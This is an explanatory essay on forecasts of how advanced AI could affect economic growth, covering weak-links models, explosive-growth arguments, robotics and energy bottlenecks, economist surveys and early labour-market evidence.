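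AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines its superhuman coder by numbers as well as speed. A company must be able to run 30 times as many of these fast agents as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. The definition doesn't require research taste, so a company could reach this milestone and still depend on people to choose its experiments.

Quality plays a larger part in the newer forecasts by Lifland and colleagues, since one of their methods relies on AI's research taste. Their method based on self-reported labour uplift mixes all three forms and also doesn't distinguish faster work from more workers.

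Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. Because every group would start from the same point, the results would help separate the limits of teamwork from the growing difficulty of research. Repeating the experiment with faster copies and with smarter models would let researchers compare speed, numbers and quality on one scale, at least for that problem.

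## From capability to economic transformation

AI raises economic output only when people use it on work that was holding output back. If an AI wrote every contract in a country overnight, builders there would not build more houses the next day. Two forecasters can therefore agree on when a TED-AI will exist and still expect very different economies. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists an OECD estimate that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to growth and an Epoch AI estimate that it will add 30 percentage points.

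### Weak links

The usual economic argument for modest growth is that many tasks are worth little unless others are also done. A hospital with unlimited diagnoses still needs nurses and beds. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in 2017. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), they found that AI could in principle make growth explode, but that the sectors hardest to improve keep it bounded. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the tasks that limit output "weak links".

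The strength of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of a single task is enough to make total output unlimited. If it is below 1, output stays finite until every task is automated. Suppose AI makes a group of tasks costless, and those tasks used to account for a share *s* of all costs. Output then rises by a factor of

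(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so making 30% of tasks costless multiplies output by 1/0.7, a gain of 43%, and making 90% costless multiplies it by ten. Amdahl's law gives the same figures for a project in which 30% or 90% of the time disappears.

The formula assumes that the freed workers do nothing else. If they and their equipment spread evenly over the remaining tasks, output rises by a further factor of 1/(1 − *s*). *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses this version, in which making 90% of tasks costless raises output 100-fold. The table shows the factor by which output rises in each case.

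| Elasticity σ | 30% costless, workers idle | 30% costless, workers move | 90% costless, workers idle | 90% costless, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Automating 90% of tasks could have an economic effect of almost any size, depending on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, the average from a review of empirical studies. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a review with a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87. Both reviews cover substitution between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower, because the capital-labour figure also includes companies' ability to respond to high wages by automating more tasks.

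They cite the history of computers as evidence for a low value. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If more computing could easily have replaced other inputs, that share should have risen.

The formula also shows why an impressive AI could have a small economic effect. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so at σ = 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only 2%. Jones and Tonetti put all cognitive labour at roughly a third of GDP. If nobody moved to other work, making that labour infinitely productive would raise GDP by 50% at σ = 0.5 and by less than 20% at σ = 0.3.

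These calculations leave out anything the AI might invent. Unlimited engineering work would probably produce better robots, which could then take over some of the physical tasks that were limiting output. A realistic forecast has to estimate how fast that would happen.

### How quickly the links give way

Jones and Tonetti simulate this process. In their model, new ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks, including parts of research, so ideas arrive faster. They fit the model to American data in two ways. The first assumes that machine productivity keeps growing 3.6 percentage points a year faster than human productivity, as it has across American business since 1950. Economic growth then rises only to about 2.5% a year by 2075. The second assumes that the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, with a gap of 9.5 points. Economic growth then approaches 10%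 a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

In the May talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) showed an updated fast scenario in which growth reaches 13%. The blogger Bayesian Investor, replying in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), dates that figure to 2040 but predicts growth of at least 30% by then, mainly because he or she expects automation to happen sooner.

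In the slower version of the model, growth follows nearly the same path for about 75 years whether AI eventually automates every task or leaves 3% of them to people forever. For this century, the pace of automation matters much more than whether some jobs will always need humans.

The historical measurements behind that pace are rough. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks each industry had automated in each period, a measurement they call "heroic". If automation was half as fast as they estimated, the data would no longer show that machines have outpaced people by much more than 0.1 points a year.

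The larger uncertainty is whether history is the right guide. AI software has recently become several times more efficient every year, which makes a gap of 9.5 points look small. But those gains apply to thinking, and a language model that is cheaper to run doesn't help a warehouse robot lift more boxes. The fast version could therefore be too slow for office work but too fast for construction.

### The case for explosive growth

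Explosive growth usually means output rising by at least 30% a year, about ten times the modern rate. Erdil and Besiroglu review three ways AI could cause it, and all three rely on AI being labour that an economy can produce.

A rich country can use its income to build more machines, but not to increase its number of adults. If AI can do people's work, the country can also buy more AI workers, which produce more income. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the chips and electricity for one human-equivalent AI would cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invested at least 20% of its output, a share that many Western countries have saved, would grow by more than 30% a year even with no new technology.

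The $15,000 comes from a central estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. If the brain performs ten times as much, each AI worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produces. But the cost of chips was halving about every two and a half years, and a decade of progress at that rate would bring the cost of each worker below $10,000.

The calculation also leaves out robots, a bigger problem for physical work. Erdil and Besiroglu note that an industrial robot cost around $100,000 in 2015. If every $15,000 AI worker needed one, the required investment rate would rise from 20% of output to over 80%. If each robot worked around the clock and replaced four people, the rate would fall to about 30%, which some East Asian countries have exceeded. So the argument is easily strong enough for office work, but for physical work it depends on robots being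 cheap or working very long hours.

Faster invention could make growth accelerate. In standard growth models, an economy that doubles all its inputs more than doubles its output, because it produces about twice as much with its existing technology and also discovers better technology. Growth doesn't accelerate this way today because the number of workers grows so slowly. Using a historical estimate of research productivity, Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth would still accelerate if doubling the inputs to production multiplied output by only a little more than 1.6.

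Even if growth didn't stay high, automating many tasks quickly could cause a huge one-time rise in output. The speed of that rise matters as much as its size. A 100-fold rise means growth of 58% a year if it takes ten years, but less than 10% a year if it takes 50.

In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu thought the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century were about even. They considered nine objections and found none decisive. Much of their disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is about timing, since the fast scenario in Jones and Tonetti's model also ends in explosive growth if AI automates every task.

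#### A century in a decade

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers technological progress rather than economic output. It estimates that fitting a century of progress into ten years would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, because extra effort brings diminishing returns. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. AI's research capacity was growing about 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a given model was falling about tenfold annually while the computing power companies had for running models was growing 2.5-fold.

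In Forethought's conservative scenario, once AI matches all human researchers combined, its capacity grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over a decade. Forethought raises the required increase to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, but this is still far below the projected growth.

But raising the target helps only if extra thinking can make up for missing experiments, and some results take years however many researchers there are. Forethought replies that overall progress is an average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation could outweigh a standstill in medicine.

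This argument conflicts with the weak-links model, in which output depends most on whatever is scarcest. Both could be right, because technical progress and economic output are different measures. A century of progress in mathematics and software could arrive in a decade while people's incomes grew much more slowly, because houses and nurses would still be scarce.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine the two ideas by modelling how advances in one field help others. In a simple simulation, they fully automate software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth heads towards infinity within six years. This result assumes that AI software keeps improving at something like its recent pace. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent such growth if automation advances fast enough.

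#### Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates how investment in chips leads to economic growth. More computing power lets AI do a larger share of tasks, which raises output, and the economy invests part of the extra output in more computing power. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth can pass 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, but that passing 30% a year requires AI to do 50% to 70% of them. After Potlogea and Ho accounted for hesitant investors, developers who capture only part of the benefit, and displaced workers who never find other work, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

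The default version uses an elasticity of about 0.6. By the weak-links formula, making 30% of tasks costless at that elasticity raises output at most 2.5-fold, even if all the freed workers move to the remaining tasks. Growth of 20% a year would use up that gain in about five years. Growth could then continue at that rate only if AI took on more tasks or other capital increased greatly.

Potlogea and Ho don't believe the model's dates. It predicted growth of 23% in 2027, which they called extremely unlikely. The optimal investment in AI for 2025, according to the model, was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Actual investment was far smaller. Investors may have missed an enormous opportunity, or they may know about obstacles that the model leaves out.

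One such obstacle is physical work. The model assumes that AI without a body can replace labour in every task, so the need to build robots doesn't delay automation. Other omissions make growth too slow. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, explains that the model leaves out technological progress outside AI, which many economists consider AI's most important potential effect. The model is therefore much more useful for showing that growth could accelerate well before full automation than for predicting when it would.

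### Robots, metal and power

Automating research may matter less for growth than automating production. Trammell and Korinek find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all the work of making more machines, even if people still did the research. Automating research alone might not have that effect.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses standard data on American industry to estimate that such an economy could double its output roughly every year if robots did all the physical work. That growth rate is far above the 30% threshold.

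Today's economy couldn't start growing that fast immediately. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* explains that the United States produces too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and metal, so it would first have to build more of the factories that make equipment for other factories. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* finds that energy is the tightest physical bottleneck with current technology, because power plants take a long time to produce enough to replace themselves. If that took two years, the energy supply could grow by at most about 65% a year, even if the industry spent all its earnings on new plants.

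Robots would also have to become much better and cheaper. In 2025 Forethought compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. For costs, it pointed to solar panels, whose price per watt fell by a factor of 200 while total installed capacity grew 100,000-fold. The price therefore fell about 27% each time capacity doubled. If robots followed the same curve, a tenfold fall in price would take about seven doublings, or roughly 150 times as many robots. If manufacturers doubled the total every year, this would take about seven years.

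### What each form of superintelligence adds

Of the three forms, speed alone adds the least to output. Suppose a factory takes one year to design, one year to get permits and two years to build. An AI that designs it in an afternoon cuts the total from four years to about three, because permits and construction take as long as before. Speed is more valuable when a customer is waiting for an answer, such as a company that needs a contract checked before it can close a deal. But a company that wants to serve more customers will usually do better with more copies of the AI.

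More copies of an AI system act like a sudden increase in the number of skilled workers. Suppose cognitive labour accounts for a third of all costs and the elasticity of substitution between it and other inputs (σ) is 0.5. Doubling the cognitive workforce would then raise output by 20%, and increasing it tenfold would raise output by 43%. Even an infinite number of cognitive workers would raise it by only 50%.

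We can combine this with Forethought's estimate that AI's capacity grows about 25-fold a year. If AI starts out doing as much cognitive work as 1% of the human workforce, and businesses put every new copy to work immediately, output would grow by about 7% in the first year, 31% in the second, which counts as explosive growth, and 7% in the third, then hardly at all. A single year of explosive growth would therefore not show that growth had permanently changed, because it could come from filling a shortage of office workers that no longer existed a year later.

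In practice the rise would be slower, because businesses need time to find uses for the copies and the copies need chips to run on. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million human-equivalent workers. That was more than half the American labour force, and the supply of chips has grown quickly since.

Better thinking could also help by removing slow steps or getting more out of each one. Suppose one in ten drugs that enter human trials succeeds. A faster researcher would choose the same drugs sooner, but a smarter one might choose better drugs, so that one in three succeeds. The same hospitals and volunteers would then yield over three times as many treatments, even if each trial took as long as before.

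Quality superintelligence is also the most likely of the three forms to make robots good enough for ordinary homes and building sites. Engineers have worked on that problem for decades, so it probably needs better methods as well as more attempts. Many copies of an AI would help by testing designs in simulation. They would help even more by writing software for thousands of different jobs once robots worked well enough to need it.

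The earliest growth should therefore come from running more copies of AI, in software and in services that people deliver through a computer, because these sectors can use extra copies without building much except data centres. Growth in factories and medicine depends more on the quality of the AI, and it should come later because even a brilliant design has to be built or tested. Faster AI would shorten the research between these two stages.

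#### Permits and licences

Laws can reserve a task for humans long after AI can do it. A country might require a human judge in every courtroom or a licensed doctor's signature on every prescription. Suppose such rules protect 5% of all tasks and AI makes the rest costless. Before any workers moved into the protected tasks, output could grow at most 20-fold if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were 0.5, and about 3.6-fold if it were 0.3.

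Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because countries that restricted AI would fall behind those that didn't. They cite Britain, which tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving. Smugglers took them abroad anyway, and Britain eventually repealed the bans. They admit that few past technologies could have raised output tenfold, so there is little precedent to go on.

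The British case shows that it is hard to stop a technology from spreading between countries, but it is weaker evidence about rules on the technology's use within a country. A hospital can't hide an unlicensed AI surgeon from its insurer, and the doctors and patients who benefit from a rule may defend it for decades. Such rules seem more likely to delay growth in particular sectors than to stop it everywhere.

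### What economists expect

For a while, the best-known low forecast was the economist Daron Acemoglu's. In 2024 he estimated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined), or about 0.7% over ten years. He assumed that most of the tasks AI could affect were either not worth much or too hard to automate reliably.

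That assumption has held up poorly, at least for software. Other economists also got higher figures from similar methods. Aghion and Bunel used estimates of what GPT-4 could do and arrived at 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year (reported in Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026). But Acemoglu's forecast covered productivity over a decade, and national statistics haven't yet clearly contradicted it.

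Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues ran the most detailed recent survey of economists' forecasts. They asked 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The median answer in every group was that the American economy would grow by 2.5% a year, compared with 1.7% in official long-run projections.

They also asked what would happen if AI progress by 2030 was "rapid". In this scenario, AI does most cognitive and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them today, and robots can work in any home or factory. The median economist expected growth of 3.3% in 2030 and 3.5% in 2050. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* gives the AI experts' figures as 3.7% and 5.3%. Neither median is close to explosive growth.

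The economists forecast a surprisingly small gain from such capable machines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which summarizes the survey, calculates that the economy of 2050 would be about 25% larger in their rapid scenario than in their main forecast. In the weak-links formula with σ = 0.5, making just a fifth of tasks costless would produce a gain that size, before any workers moved. With σ = 0.3, the share of tasks would have to be about 40%. Either the economists expect businesses to leave most of AI's abilities unused for 20 years, or they expect something else to cancel much of the benefit.

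In their written explanations, some forecasters expected power plants, data centres and robot factories to take many years to build. Others expected an ageing population, trade wars or political instability to offset part of the gains. Several pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. That record is a reasonable starting point, but it covers only economies that could not manufacture workers, and AI and robots could change that.

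The economists were also very uncertain about growth in the rapid scenario, with an 80% range of 1% to 7% for 2050. In a separate simulation, RAND found that AI that fully replaces workers would raise annual growth by an average of 3.8 percentage points compared with AI that only assists them. RAND treats this as an upper bound because it assumes that such AI is safe and that companies deploy it successfully.

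Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance in the survey, which ended before most of the year's surprises, and many would presumably give it a higher chance now. But if each economist expects that scenario to add only one point to growth, raising its chance from 14% to 50% would add less than 0.4 points to the average forecast. Karger and colleagues found that economists disagree mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive. Better benchmark scores are therefore unlikely to bring their growth forecasts much closer together.

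### The economy so far

By the end of 2025, AI assisted with about 5.7% of work tasks. If it made each of those tasks a quarter cheaper, labour costs would fall by about 1.4%. Since labour receives around two thirds of national income, output could rise by roughly 1%, or about 0.3 percentage points a year over the three years since ChatGPT came out. Ordinary ups and downs in the economy are often larger, so an effect of that size could fail to show in the GDP figures.

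Karger and colleagues came to a similar conclusion in March 2026. They thought AI might already be affecting some workers, but that its effect on the whole economy was hard to separate from normal fluctuations. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue is growing fast but is only about 0.1% of world output.

The clearest sign of AI's effect on the job market is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Wages in those occupations rose, which suggests companies were hiring fewer beginners and relying more on experienced staff.

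Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was just as common at companies that hadn't adopted generative AI, so something else, such as weaker demand in the same industries, may have caused at least part of it. Karger and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Davis, which found that sectors highly exposed to AI had lagged behind the rest of the economy in employment since late 2022, but that their wages had not fallen. Another study found that the overall mix of occupations had barely changed.

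These results fit the weak-links model, in which automating part of a job can make the rest of it more valuable. Jones gives the example of radiologists, who do more than read scans and so have become more numerous and better paid since Hinton predicted that AI would replace them. Pay falls when a machine can do the whole job, as Jones expects will happen to Uber drivers. The results also fit the view that AI has only just become good enough to matter, since most of the data predate the agents of 2026.

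### Does adoption have to be slow?

Economists often say that important technologies take decades to change the economy. Jones notes that electricity and computers each took about 50 years.

The usual reply is that AI workers can do much of the work of adopting AI themselves. People had to redesign factories around electric motors and teach staff to use them, but a sufficiently capable AI could read a company's records, write software to connect its old systems, and learn the job from the people who do it now. It could also use the company's existing computers and programs, so office work would need much less rebuilding than factories did.

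Software development is the best test so far of how AI capability changes the economy. Within about two years, many teams went from writing most of their code themselves to letting AI write nearly all of it, so adoption can be fast. But the number of releases rose far less than the amount of code, because people still had to decide what to build.

Jones makes the same point about research. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. An AI that adopts itself would have to make those decisions too, so the reply is a stronger argument about a future TED-AI than about the AI of 2026.

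Even a TED-AI couldn't give itself a medical licence or pour concrete. It could save some time by preparing the application and managing the builders, but regulators and construction crews would still limit how fast the work gets done. In sectors that need neither, AI may spread fastest through new companies organised around it from the start, rather than through existing companies that have to change. If that is happening, companies with very few employees should take customers from much larger competitors well before national growth rates change.
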